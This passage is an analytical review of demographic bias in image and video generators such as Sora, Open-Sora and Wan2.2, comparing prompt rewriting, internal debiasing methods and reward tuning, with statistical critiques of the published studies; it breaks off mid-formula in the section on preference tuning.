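Objects in a prompt can also change the gender balance of the people generated. In *How Bias Binds*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) added clothes and accessories to occupation prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Adding "wearing a scarf" raised the gender imbalance for an assistant from below 0.6 to above 0.9, while "carrying a briefcase" made secretaries and other mostly female roles more balanced. The effect of a hat's colour depended on the job. A green hat increased the imbalance for several office jobs but reduced it for farmers and guards.

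A phrase's gender association can differ from the sum of its words' associations. In CLIP's embeddings, "pink" is close to pictures of women and "hat" is fairly close to pictures of men, yet "an assistant wearing a pink hat" is strongly associated with women. Embedding Arithmetic calculates its edit direction from occupations alone, so the direction doesn't account for the hat. If "nurse" already needs an edit twice as strong as "carpenter" does, "a nurse in a pink hat" may need an even stronger one.

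Existing built-in methods worked poorly on these prompts. On average, the unchanged model had a gender imbalance of 0.69 and a prompt-alignment score of 0.63. SelfDisc, which adds a learned direction inside the denoiser, reduced the imbalance only to 0.61. FairQueue reduced it to 0.04, but alignment fell to 0.45, and many of its pictures no longer showed a recognisable profession.

Li and colleagues did better with a method that removes the gender component from selected words and then monitors the picture as it forms. If the picture leans towards one gender, the method adds back some of the other gender's component. The imbalance was 0.04 and the alignment score was 0.62. They didn't test the explicit prompt "a male assistant wearing a pink hat", although their examples suggest that Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws such men less well than women.

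They also found that gender information spreads across neighbouring words. Removing the "woman" direction from "assistant", "pink" or "hat" alone didn't change who appeared. Removing it from all three words of "a pink hat" produced a man. When they removed it from both "an assistant" and "a pink hat", the generator drew a hat with nobody wearing it, probably because the direction for "woman" also carries much of the meaning of "person".

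## Sora: a video model that outsiders could change only through prompts

OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024 and kept the weights private, so outside researchers could influence whom it depicted only by changing the prompt. Naming a gender usually worked, but general requests for fairness did not balance the results. One request produced ten male CEOs in a row, and another shifted videos towards women and Black people in almost every job, including jobs that Sora already associated with women.

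OpenAI itself had more options. A spokesperson quoted in WIRED's *OpenAI’s Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases* (2025) said that the company researches changes to both its training data and users' prompts. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes a language model that rewrites users' prompts, partly by "grounding people with specific attributes". This model may therefore have changed sentences that researchers added to their prompts before the generator received them. Neither of the two academic studies below discusses this possibility.

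### Twelve prompts, ten videos each

In *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2025), Nadeem, Sohail and colleagues gave Sora 12 neutral prompts, such as "A doctor working" and "A confident person". They made ten five-second videos from each prompt and counted the men and women.

| People shown | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Only women | Nurse, secretary |
| Mostly women | Attractive, frail, shy, emotional |
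| Roughly balanced | Ugly, doctor |
| Mostly men | Confident, rational, CEO |
| Only men | Muscular |

The result for doctors is uncertain, because the paper calls them "somewhat balanced" in one place and mostly men in another.

The researchers then tried to change these defaults. Prompts that stated a gender, such as "A male nurse" and "A muscular female person", produced the requested gender, though the paper does not give the number of videos. When they used a general instruction, "A CEO working. It could be male or female", all ten CEOs were men, although each video on its own satisfied the prompt.

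Ten men in ten runs do rule out an even split, which would give that result about once in 1,000 tries. They don't show that the added sentence had no effect. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of women runs from 0 to

$$1 - 0.025^{1/10} \approx 0.31,$$

because a generator that drew women 31% of the time would still produce ten men in a row in 2.5% of tests. Sora's CEOs were nearly all men to begin with. If the sentence had raised the share of women from 2% to 20%, ten runs would still have shown only men about one time in nine. Getting the upper limit below 5% would have taken 72 videos without a single woman.

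Nadeem and colleagues conclude that indirect instructions alone cannot overcome Sora's stereotypes. They tested only one sentence on one occupation, which is too little evidence for that conclusion, although the result is consistent with the effect of similar sentences in image generators.

### Explicit requests that failed

WIRED ran a larger test in March 2025, with 25 prompts and ten videos for each. The defaults were just as strong. No pilots were women, and all ten flight attendants were. But several prompts that named an attribute failed:

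| Prompt | Videos that clearly missed the request |
|---|---|
| "A white person running" | 4 of 10 showed a Black runner in white clothes |
| "A fat person running" | 7 of 10 showed someone who was not fat |
| "An interracial relationship" | 8 of 10 showed two Black or two White people |
| "a couple with one Black partner and one white partner" | 5 of 10 showed two Black people |

In all five failures of the last prompt, one partner wore a white shirt and the other a black one. Sora had evidently applied the colour words to the clothes, much as simple rewriting rules confuse a white truck with a White person. A different term might avoid that mistake, but it wouldn't help with the runners who were supposed to be fat. WIRED suggests the training data may contain few such people, or content moderation may have interfered.

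These rates are also rough, since five failures in ten are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 19% to 81%. Still, Nadeem and colleagues' success with gender clearly doesn't extend to every attribute. Software that added randomly chosen attributes to Sora's prompts could probably have balanced men and women, but not body sizes.

### How VEAT scores a set of videos

The most detailed study of Sora is *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, by Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026). They generated 3,660 videos in sets of 30, entering the prompts by hand because Sora had no public programming interface at the time. The sets covered 17 occupations and seven awards (the six Nobel Prizes and the Turing Award, computing's highest honour). A typical prompt was "A video of the face of a nurse on a gray background."

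Instead of counting men and women, the main analysis measures how closely the videos resemble reference videos of known groups. For gender, it works like this:

1. The software takes 20 frames from each five-second video, one every quarter of a second. CLIP's image encoder turns each frame into an embedding, and the software averages the 20 embeddings into one.
2. It does the same for reference videos made from prompts for men and for women.
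3. For each nurse video, it calculates the average similarity to the men and subtracts the average similarity to the women.
4. It averages these differences over the 30 nurse videos and divides by their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary from video to video.

If $A$ is the set of men and $B$ the set of women, the difference for a video $x$ and the resulting effect size $d$ are

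$$s(x) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(x,a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(x,b), \qquad d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_x s(x)}{\operatorname{sd}_x s(x)}.$$

Suppose the nurse videos have an average similarity of 0.78 to the men and 0.80 to the women. The average difference is −0.02, and if the standard deviation across videos is 0.025, then $d = -0.8$. A positive score means that the videos are closer to men than to women or, for race, closer to White people than to Black people. A negative score means the opposite. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

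The scores rank the 17 occupations well. The gender score had a correlation of 0.93 with the percentage of US workers in each occupation who are men, and the race score had a correlation of 0.83 with the percentage who are White.

The scores are much worse at showing whether a set of videos is balanced. Doctors scored −0.04 for gender, where zero should indicate balance, yet human raters saw men in more than 27 of the 30 videos. Sun and colleagues attribute the mismatch to features such as clothing and glasses, which can make a video of a male doctor resemble the reference videos of women. When they instead used videos of male and female doctors as references, the score rose above 0.8.

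### Asking Sora to be unbiased

To test a remedy, the researchers added a general instruction to their prompts, adapted from work on language models: "Please ensure that your response is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." A second version replaced "response" with "output". The table shows the main effect sizes before and after.

| Videos | Attribute | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
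|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, lawyer, engineer, scientist, postsecondary teacher | Race | Average 0.93, towards White people | Between −0.2 and 0.2 |
| Janitor, postal worker, security guard, bus driver, cashier | Race | Average 0.27, towards White people | Janitor, postal worker and security guard turned negative, towards Black people |
| Nurse, elementary school teacher | Gender | Towards women | Further towards women |
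| Nobel Peace Prize winner | Gender | −0.10 | −0.23 ("response"), −0.26 ("output") |

Adding the sentence shifted the videos in the same direction wherever they started. Videos that had leaned towards men or White people became more neutral by this measure, and those that had leaned towards women leaned further towards them. The training text may link words such as "unbiased" and "stereotypes" with women and Black people more than with White men, or OpenAI's rewriter may have responded to the sentence by adding particular attributes. Outsiders had no way to tell these explanations apart.

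Sun and colleagues use janitors and postal workers as their main example of a correction that makes bias worse, since both jobs "became more associated with Black individuals". The shift did occur, but the example is misleading because Sora's uncorrected videos of both jobs leaned White. Sun and colleagues had classed the jobs as Black-associated based on stereotypes and workforce figures. The corrective sentence reversed Sora's lean rather than deepening it.

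Whether the reversal is an improvement depends on the target. About 60% of US janitors are White and 18% are Black, so a lean towards Black people moves the videos away from the real workforce. Someone who wants equal shares might prefer a slight lean towards Black people to a larger one towards White people. Someone who worries mainly about the stereotype of the Black janitor would consider any shift towards Black people harmful.

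The gender results are a better fit for the claim that the skew worsened, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. With 30 videos, the standard error is about 0.18 for an effect size near zero and about 0.26 for the difference between two such scores. The Peace Prize score changed by only 0.13 to 0.16, which could easily be chance.

All ten of Sora's nurses were women in the test by Nadeem and colleagues, and so were all ten in WIRED's. If nearly all of the nurses in this study were women too, the sentence could hardly have added more. The effect size could still have become more negative if the women looked more like the reference women. It could also have done so if they looked more like one another, because less variation makes the denominator smaller. A worse score therefore doesn't have to mean that fewer men appeared.

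Counts from other generators support the concern that prompting can over-correct. When Raza and colleagues asked DALL-E 3 for diversity, the share of women among the CEOs it depicted rose from 70% to 100%. Prompt editing later over-corrected the depiction of teachers in the video model Open-Sora.

### How an average can hide the damage

A study that reports only the average size of the bias can miss this kind of failure. Suppose a sentence raises the share of women by 20 percentage points in each of four occupations, and the target is half. (These figures are invented.)

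| Occupation | Women before | Women after | Distance from half, before | Distance from half, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 10% | 30% | 40 | 20 |
| Pilot | 10% | 30% | 40 | 20 |
| Doctor | 30% | 50% | 20 | 0 |
| Nurse | 80% | 100% | 30 | 50 |
| Average | 32.5% | 52.5% | 32.5 | 22.5 |

The average distance falls by almost a third, so the sentence appears to work, even though no male nurses remain. Averaging the shares themselves makes the result look even better. Women now make up 52.5% of the people overall, which looks close to perfect, because the extra women among nurses offset the shortage of women among engineers and pilots.

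The abstract by Sun and colleagues mixes up the two ideas. It describes a steady "reduction in the magnitude of effect sizes", but when a score goes from −0.10 to −0.26, the signed score falls and its magnitude grows.

The remedy is to measure the direction of each default before correcting it. If women have a share $p$ of the videos, the target is $q$ and the sentence adds $\delta$, the result ends up closer to the target only when

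$$q - p > \frac{\delta}{2}.$$

In the example, the sentence improves balance only where women start below 40%. It would take an occupation from 45% women to 65%, which is less balanced. A company could add the sentence for engineers and pilots, leave nearly balanced occupations alone, and ask for men among the nurses.

This means measuring each occupation with the wording that people will actually use. Sun and colleagues found that adding the word "working" to their prompts increased the share of men in the videos, so a default measured on portraits may not hold for scenes of people at work. It also means generating enough videos to be sure which gender the default favors, which takes many more videos for an occupation close to an even split than for nurses.

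Drawing explicit attributes at random avoids most of this work, as long as the generator follows them. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that "overcorrections can be equally harmful", but it did not explain how it would detect them.

### What the Sora tests leave out

Sun and colleagues conclude that prompt-based mitigation is not enough and that developers need to intervene in the data or the embeddings. Their experiment can't support a comparison between the two approaches, because it includes no built-in method, which nobody outside OpenAI could have applied to Sora. The only prompt-level remedy they tested was a general instruction in two nearly identical wordings. They didn't test the obvious alternative of balancing an occupation with prompts that specify gender and race, although they had already used prompts for men and women and for "European American" and "African American" people to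 make the reference videos.

The grey background is a reasonable choice for measurement because it keeps offices and hospital wards out of the embeddings, but it also excludes most of what people use video for. As a check, the researchers made 30 videos of busier scenes, such as a librarian putting a book back on a shelf, covering four occupations and two awards. Human raters mostly saw the demographic leanings that the portraits had suggested. This supports the findings about Sora's defaults, but the researchers didn't test the debiasing sentence in these scenes.

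Averaging 20 frames into one embedding also discards their order, so it could hide a face drifting from one apparent race to another during the clip. This probably matters little in five seconds of a nearly still face, but it would matter in a longer scene with movement.

A balanced set of people can still leave other stereotypes in place. In WIRED's videos of people at work, half of the women were smiling and none of the men were. All ten people generated for "A disabled person" sat in wheelchairs. Sun and colleagues compared videos of named groups with videos of pleasant words, such as "love" and "peace", and unpleasant ones, such as "murder" and "filth". Videos of White people were much closer to the pleasant videos than videos of Black people were ($d = 1.13$), even though the prompts had specified who should appear. Part of this difference may come from the people who happened to appear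 in the videos of love and peace, but specifying people's attributes in a prompt controls only some of what viewers see.

### Sora 2 and the end of the product

Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Later in 2026, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company planned to bring it back. For now, researchers can't repeat the tests on Sora, but they can redo the counts using the videos that Nadeem and colleagues published.

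Sora 2, released in September 2025, has had at least one outside test. For its *AI Diversity Report*, the video-editing company Kapwing generated clips with Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and two Chinese models, Kling and Hailuo. Women were 21.6% of the lawyers across the four models, compared with 41.2% of American lawyers in 2023, as reported in LawNext's *AI Video Tools Depict Lawyers and Judges as Women at Far Lower* (2026). This figure describes the models' default output, not their response to a request for fairness, and it doesn't give Sora 2's share separately. The contents page of OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) lists no section on demographic bias, although the card for the first Sora had a short one on representation.

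## Prompt rewriting against internal methods in video: Open-Sora and Wan2.2

Open video models let researchers compare changing the prompt with changing the generator, which was not possible with Sora. Two 2026 papers made this comparison, one on Open-Sora and one on Alibaba's Wan2.2. In both, writing a gender into the prompt usually balanced men and women better than any internal method tested. Neither comparison was fair, though, because on Open-Sora the prompts were awkwardly worded and the videos looked worse, and on Wan2.2 the internal methods were all taken from image generators.

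### A point between "male nurse" and "female nurse"

FairT2V, which Zhong and colleagues published in January 2026, replaces the embedding of a neutral prompt with a blend of the embeddings of two prompts that state a gender. For "A nurse is working", the software also encodes "A female nurse is working" and "A male nurse is working", and these two embeddings are called anchors. Open-Sora draws most nurses as women by default, so the female prompt gives the majority anchor and the male prompt gives the minority anchor.

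The software scales the embeddings to length 1, which places them on the surface of a sphere, and picks a point on the arc between the anchors. If $\theta$ is the angle between them, the new embedding is

$$v_{\text{fair}} = \frac{\sin(\lambda\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,v_{\text{maj}} + \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,v_{\text{min}}.$$

A $\lambda$ of 0 gives the minority anchor, 1 gives the majority anchor, and 0.5 gives the midpoint. When the neutral prompt is closer to the majority anchor, the software sets

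$$\lambda = \frac{\delta_{\text{maj}}}{\delta_{\text{maj}} + \delta_{\text{min}}},$$

where the two $\delta$s are the angles from the neutral prompt to each anchor. Suppose "a nurse" is 20° from "a female nurse" and 30° from "a male nurse". Then $\lambda$ is 0.4, and the new embedding lies slightly on the male side of the midpoint. A stronger lean towards women would move it further towards "male nurse".

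The published rule makes $\lambda$ negative when the neutral prompt is closer to the minority anchor, which moves the embedding past that anchor instead of back towards the middle. For example, swapping angles of 25° and 26° changes $\lambda$ from 0.49 to −0.51. This shouldn't happen often if the majority label is right, but it could for an occupation that starts near balance.

FairT2V uses the same edited embedding for every video of a nurse. It therefore relies on the denoiser to produce an even mix from a point near the middle, and no step in the method checks whether this happens.

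FairT2V uses the edited embedding only in the early denoising steps and then switches back to the original, which is meant to keep faces and movement steady. With $T$ steps in total, the edit lasts for

$$T \cdot \text{sigmoid}\bigl(1 - \cos(v, v_{\text{fair}})\bigr)$$

steps, where $v$ is the original embedding. The sigmoid of zero is 0.5, and the expression in brackets can't be negative, so "early" means at least the first 25 of 50 steps. The cutoff hardly adapts, either. At a cosine of 0.9 it is 26.

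*LightFair* applies its correction late, but its recommended starting point is only a quarter of the way through, so the two schedules overlap in the second quarter. *FairGen* (Kang, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested the timing on Stable Diffusion 2 by correcting for a quarter of the steps at a time. Gender bias was lowest with the middle quarter (0.231), followed by the last (0.276) and the first (0.496). Correction may work best in the middle of the process, at least for images.

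### The Open-Sora test

Zhong and colleagues compared FairT2V with FairImagen's embedding projection and with explicit attribute prompts. Each method produced 60 short videos for each of four occupations. Gemini 2.5 Flash and human annotators both labelled the gender of the people in each video. The scores below are Jensen–Shannon divergences from an equal gender split, with the automatic score first and the human score second. Zero means equal shares, and 0.216 means only one gender appeared.

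| Occupation | Unmodified | FairImagen | FairT2V | Explicit prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0.135 / 0.216 | 0.140 / 0.216 | 0.028 / 0.045 | 0.010 / 0.003 |
| Doctor | 0.107 / 0.153 | 0.116 / 0.110 | 0.021 / 0.017 | 0.001 / 0.000 |
| Nurse | 0.172 / 0.192 | 0.154 / 0.166 | 0.015 / 0.023 | 0.002 / 0.006 |
| Teacher | 0.007 / 0.009 | 0.082 / 0.007 | 0.021 / 0.007 | 0.036 / 0.002 |

Explicit prompts came closest to gender balance for all four occupations, according to the human labels. The majority gender's share of CEOs fell from 100% to about 78% with FairT2V and 58% with explicit prompts, while FairImagen barely helped.

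Teachers are the exception in the automatic labels, and Zhong and colleagues treat them as a case of over-correction. Explicit prompts raised the score for teachers from 0.007 to 0.036, equivalent to going from about 62% of one gender to 76%. But FairT2V also raised it, to 0.021, so by the same labels the paper is wrong to say that FairT2V avoids making balanced cases worse. The human annotators saw no such problem with either method.

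Over-correction would also be hard to explain, because Open-Sora reliably generated the gender named in the prompt when Zhong and colleagues tested this separately. If the software specifies men and women equally often and the generator follows the prompt, the original default no longer matters, and 60 draws at even odds would almost never produce a 76% majority. Labelling errors seem a more likely cause.

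Explicit prompts lowered video quality. Their videos averaged 0.312 across the four occupations on FAST-VQA, an automatic measure of how good a clip looks, compared with 0.352 for the unmodified model and 0.396 for FairT2V. In a study, 24 participants also ranked FairT2V's videos highest most often.

A second measure, Fréchet Video Distance, compares a set of videos with a reference set. The distance was between 51% and 124% greater for explicit prompts than for FairT2V, depending on the occupation. The paper gives no distance for the unmodified model, which suggests that its videos were the reference. If so, correcting the bias increases the distance, because a set in which half of the nurses are men differs more from the original videos of women. This can't fully explain the results, since teachers needed little correction and had the largest distance.

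The wording of the prompts may have contributed, because the software added phrases such as "female person" to the prompt instead of writing "a female nurse". Zhong and colleagues had already made 100 videos of each gender per occupation with the more natural wording while studying the source of the bias. An equal mix of those videos would have been balanced, but they report no quality scores for them.

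### A baseline with a misleading name

Zhong and colleagues call their explicit-prompt baseline FairDiff, after Fair Diffusion, and describe their version as consistent with the original design. However, the original changes the denoising process and leaves the prompt alone. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, the journal version of *Fair Diffusion* (2023), add a third term to ordinary classifier-free guidance:

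$$\hat{\epsilon}_{\text{fair}} = \hat{\epsilon} + \gamma(z_t, c_e, s_e).$$

Here $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the usual guided prediction, $z_t$ is the noisy image and $c_e$ is a pair of encoded instructions such as "female person" and "male person". At every step, the denoiser makes extra predictions for the instructions, and $\gamma$ steers the image towards one and away from the other. The settings $s_e$ control the strength and direction. The method picks at random which gender to promote in each image, and it can use a lookup table to identify the prompts that need this steering.

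The original worked well in its own test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which used 250 images for each of about 150 occupations. The median share of women was within four percentage points of half, both for occupations that leaned female in the training data and for those that leaned male. Individual occupations still varied, and "dishwasher" was especially difficult because the training images for that word mostly show the machine.

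Other researchers got much weaker results from Fair Diffusion. In the *LightFair* experiments, also on Stable Diffusion 1.5, gender bias was 0.79 with Fair Diffusion and 0.73 without it. Kang and colleagues measured a 34.5% reduction on simple occupation prompts but only 2.7% on their own benchmark, which includes more complicated scenes.

The good scores on Open-Sora therefore support adding words to the prompt, but they don't show how guidance during denoising would perform on video. Zhong and colleagues cite *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) for their implementation. Friedrich and colleagues, by contrast, treat prompt engineering as a separate approach and criticise it for changing the generated content too much.

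### When FairT2V edits the other text encoder

Open-Sora has two text encoders, CLIP and T5, a language model from Google. The main test edited only the CLIP embedding, which summarises the whole prompt. T5 supplies finer information about each token, and editing its output went badly:

| Embedding edited | CEO and doctor | Nurse and teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.090 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.018 |
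| T5 | 0.122 | 0.147 |
| Both | 0.122 | 0.144 |

Zhong and colleagues call this severe over-debiasing. The scores alone can't establish that, because the divergence doesn't indicate which gender is in the majority. For CEOs and doctors, the score is almost identical with the T5 edit and with no edit, so the edit may have had no effect or may have reversed the gender imbalance. A reversal is more likely, because adding the T5 edit to the CLIP edit eliminated the CLIP edit's benefit, which an edit with no effect couldn't have done.

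FairT2V needs a CLIP text encoder to edit, which seriously limits where it can be used. Wan2.2, for instance, has none and encodes prompts with a multilingual relative of T5.

### Mem2Fair: ask for whoever is missing

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mem2Fair*, returned to explicit prompts but chose the attribute by checking earlier videos. Their system handles each request as follows:

1. If the prompt already states the attribute, the software passes it to the generator unchanged.
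2. Otherwise, a small language model matches the prompt to an occupation on a fixed list, and the software looks up who appeared in earlier videos of that occupation.
3. The software selects the group that falls furthest short. For the first video, or when the mix is already close enough to the target, it draws a group at random in the target proportions.
4. The language model writes the selected group into the prompt, with instructions to keep the action and setting.
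5. The generator makes the video, and a face classifier labels the person in it.
6. The software adds that label to the occupation's record, even if it differs from the group requested. If the classifier finds no usable face, the record stays the same.

For an equal gender target, "close enough" means between 40% and 60% men. Suppose the record for doctors shows 75% men and 25% women. The closest acceptable mix is 60% men and 40% women. Writing the recorded mix as $\hat{p}$ and the closest acceptable one as $q$, the software calculates

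$$g = \hat{p} - q = (0.75, 0.25) - (0.60, 0.40) = (0.15, -0.15)$$

and requests the group with the lowest value, which is women. "A doctor rushing through a hospital corridor" becomes "a female doctor rushing through a hospital corridor". If the record contained three men and one woman, a successful request would bring men down to three in five, or exactly 60%. The next choice would then be random again.

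The software records the person shown rather than the person requested, so it can compensate for failed requests without first measuring how often they fail. If Wan2.2 often generates a man when the prompt specifies a female mover, women remain underrepresented in the record and the software keeps specifying them in new prompts. DebiasPI used a similar count for images, but with quotas for a planned batch instead of an open-ended stream of requests.

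Like other rewriters, Mem2Fair has difficulty with context. It checks whether a prompt states a gender, but not whether the subject determines one. If it matches a prompt for a medieval pope to an occupation with too few women, it could therefore change the prompt to request a woman.

### What the convergence bound covers

Chen and colleagues prove a bound with Blackwell approachability, a 1956 theory about steering a running average into a chosen region. After $n$ labelled videos of one occupation, the expected squared distance between the recorded mix and the acceptable range is at most

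$$\xi + \frac{2}{n}.$$

The proof assumes that whenever the record is outside the range, the next video will on average move it closer, or move it further away by no more than a small amount, $\xi$. If the generator always depicts the requested group, $\xi$ can be zero and the expected distance approaches zero. If it doesn't always do so, $\xi$ may be positive, and the bound never falls below $\xi$ however many videos the generator makes.

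The bound is weak for the experiments, which used eight videos per occupation. At $n = 8$ it is 0.25 even with perfect compliance. A record containing only men has a squared distance of 0.32, so the theorem barely rules out complete failure. It would take 100 videos to lower the bound to the distance of a 70–30 split, so the practical case for Mem2Fair has to rest on its measured results.

### Results on Wan2.2 and two commercial models

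The main test covered gender in 50 occupations. The parity score pools all the videos, and a score of 1 means equal numbers of men and women. The bias score measures how far the share of men or women in each occupation is from half, averaged across occupations, so 0.5 means every occupation had only one gender.

| Method | Parity | Bias within occupations | Prompt alignment | Video quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
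| Wan2.2, unmodified | 0.336 | 0.384 | 0.198 | 0.907 |
| FairGen | 0.360 | 0.500 | 0.171 | 0.852 |
| FairImagen | 0.287 | 0.367 | 0.174 | 0.887 |
| LightFair | 0.342 | 0.369 | 0.189 | 0.891 |
| Mem2Fair | 0.917 | 0.052 | 0.194 | 0.898 |

The parity scores correspond to about 83% men for the unmodified model and a 54–46 split for Mem2Fair. None of the internal methods changed the overall mix much.

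Mem2Fair lowered average quality by only about 1%, mostly because image quality fell from 0.743 to 0.726, and lowered prompt alignment by about 2%. Explicit prompts seemed to reduce quality more on Open-Sora, though the two papers used different quality measures. Writing the gender into the sentence naturally may have helped Mem2Fair preserve quality.

Chen and colleagues repeated the gender test under other conditions:

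| Test | Parity, unmodified | Best internal method | Parity, Mem2Fair | Bias, Mem2Fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 other occupations | 0.290 | 0.290 | 0.693 | 0.173 |
| Complex prompts | 0.319 | 0.306 | 0.856 | 0.075 |
| Target of 25% men | 0.193 | 0.204 | 0.871 | 0.097 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.586 | not tested | 0.950 | 0.025 |
| Kling v2.6 | 0.122 | not tested | 0.864 | 0.073 |

The drop on the 25 other occupations is puzzling. The trained methods hadn't seen these occupations, but Mem2Fair needs no training and starts every test with an empty record, so new occupations shouldn't put it at a disadvantage. The language model may have matched some of them to the wrong entries on its list, so that different occupations shared a record. Wan2.2 may also follow gender requests less reliably for these jobs. Chen and colleagues don't say which happened.

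Complex prompts, which used actions from an American database of job tasks, caused much less trouble. When the target was 25% men, the result was probably about 35%. Much of that gap is by design, since the tolerance allowed up to 40%.

Seedance 2.0, from ByteDance, and Kling v2.6 are closed commercial models, so changing the prompt was the only option. The method greatly improved both. Kling's output went from about 94% one gender to 57%.

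The Seedance bias score is lower than the published rules should produce. If the generator always follows the prompt, the split after seven videos is always four to three. That is within the tolerance, so the eighth choice is random, and about half of the occupations should finish at five to three. The average bias would then be about 0.06. Wan2.2's score of 0.052 fits this well, but Seedance's score of 0.025 over 50 occupations would be very unlikely by chance. The Seedance test may have used different settings.

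Mem2Fair also had the best scores on Wan2.2 for six racial groups and three age groups.

### What feedback adds to a random choice

Chen and colleagues also tested versions of Mem2Fair with parts removed, which separates the effect of naming a gender from the effect of watching the results:

| How the software chose the gender | Parity on Wan2.2 |
|---|---|
| No gender added | 0.336 |
| Random choice for each prompt | 0.764 |
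| Record of the genders requested | 0.793 |
| Record of the genders seen in the videos | 0.917 |

About three-quarters of the improvement came from naming a randomly chosen gender in the prompt, a baseline that the fine-tuning and system-prompt studies did not include. Counting requests improved the overall mix only a little, and checking the videos improved it considerably more.

Keeping a separate record for each occupation also matters. With one record for all 50, parity was still fairly good at 0.820, but the bias within occupations rose to 0.239. With a shared record, women among the nurses can offset their absence among the engineers. Separate records also reduce the imbalance that random choices can produce with only eight videos per occupation.

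However, the same classifier seems to have been used to guide the software and measure the results, since DeepFace is the only one named in the paper. If DeepFace labeled 20% of women as men, it would count 40% women in a set with equal numbers of women and men, and parity would be 0.8, about what the versions without feedback scored. Mem2Fair would then request more women until the labels balanced, at which point 62.5% of the people shown would actually be women. Part of the gain from 0.793 to 0.917 could come from compensating for the classifier's mistakes rather than for bias in Wan2.2. Human labels, which Zhong and colleagues collected for Open-Sora, would help to distinguish the two.

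Feedback can also guide an internal method. Kang and colleagues' FairGen keeps a record of past images for groups of similar prompts and picks the gender that is short. It then leaves the user's prompt alone and steers the denoiser, using the difference between its predictions for, say, "a female computer programmer" and "a male computer programmer". On Stable Diffusion 2, this reduced gender bias from 0.734 to 0.231. Fine-tuning with Shen and colleagues' method reached 0.339, and explicit prompts with a randomly chosen gender reached 0.508. (The published formula can't give a score above 0.5 for an equal target, so the ranking is more reliable than the sizes.)

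Kang and colleagues gave feedback only to the internal method, while Chen and colleagues gave it only to the prompts. In each experiment, the approach that received feedback performed better. Neither experiment compares the two approaches with the same feedback. Both systems require a company to keep information derived from users' requests, which Kang and colleagues acknowledge as a privacy concern.

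### Image methods moved to video

The poor results of the three internal methods on Wan2.2 look very different from their results on the image generators they were designed for:

| Method | Original generator | Gender result there | Bias on Wan2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairGen | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Discrepancy 0.424 → 0.003 | 0.384 → 0.500 |
| FairImagen | Stable Diffusion 3 | Fairness 0.17 → 0.56 | 0.384 → 0.367 |
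| LightFair | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Bias 0.73 → 0.30 | 0.384 → 0.369 |

The FairGen in this comparison has no feedback and is unrelated to Kang and colleagues' method of the same name. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FairGen*, attach small trainable adapters to the layers where the denoiser takes in the text, with one adapter for each group. Training needs no photographs. The frozen generator predicts the noise for "CEO" and for "female", and the adapter for women learns to move the CEO prediction towards the female one:

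$$\epsilon(\text{CEO}) + \eta\,[\epsilon(\text{female}) - \epsilon(\text{CEO})].$$

For each image, the software then chooses an adapter at random, so it applies a random attribute with an adapter instead of a word in the prompt.

That makes the score of 0.500 on Wan2.2 very odd, because it means that within each occupation, all eight videos showed the same gender. Working adapters would have produced a mix of genders, and adapters with no effect would have left the score near 0.384. The most likely explanation is that something went wrong when Chen and colleagues adapted the method. They don't describe how they adapted any of the three methods.

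LightFair has a more basic compatibility problem. It retrains the text encoder until the embedding of "CEO" is equally far from the average image embedding for male CEOs and the one for female CEOs. This is possible with CLIP, which places text and images in the same space, but Wan2.2's text encoder handles only text. Chen and colleagues must have changed the method, and the version they tested may have lost the part that made it work.

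FairImagen has done poorly on two video models. Zhong and colleagues describe applying its projection to Open-Sora but don't mention the random push towards a demographic group, which produced most of FairImagen's benefit on images.

Some internal methods transfer between models. Jiang and colleagues trained their adapters on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and got nearly the same balance on versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0, though these models are closely related. *LightFair* reports success on versions of Stable Diffusion with a transformer denoiser, the type that Wan2.2 also uses. Moving from images to video, with a different text encoder as well, is a much bigger change.

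The Wan2.2 comparison also omitted FairFlow and FairT2V, the internal methods that seem best suited to it. FairFlow steers image generators with transformer denoisers while they run, without full retraining. FairT2V was made for video, and the Mem2Fair paper cites it but doesn't test it. FairT2V might have failed on Wan2.2, as it did with Open-Sora's T5 encoder. But with CLIP it reduced the imbalance score for CEOs by almost 80%, so internal methods can work in video when they suit the model.

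## Changing the reward when training a video model

Developers often finish training a video model by tuning it towards clips that people prefer. This preference tuning can also change whom the model depicts. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues tuned one video model with several rewards. A widely used quality reward raised the share of men from about 90% to 96%, while a reward built to favour women lowered it to 65%. The researchers didn't compare this correction with changing the prompt.

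### How preference tuning works

Preference tuning starts with people comparing outputs. For the dataset in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025), annotators compared two clips made from the same prompt on visual quality, motion and how well they matched the text. An annotator may still judge a clip better because of the person in it, even though none of these criteria is about who should appear.

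A reward model then learns to predict the choices. It gives an output $y$ a score $r(y,c)$ for the prompt $c$, and in the usual version the chance that people choose $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(y_1,c) - r(y_2,c)]}}.$$

If annotators choose one clip over another 73% of the time, its score should be about one point higher.

Finally, developers train the generator to produce outputs with high scores. Cai and colleagues used reward models trained on still images, which is common practice for video, and applied them to the frames. The training loss was roughly

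$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diffusion}} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} r(x_m, c),$$

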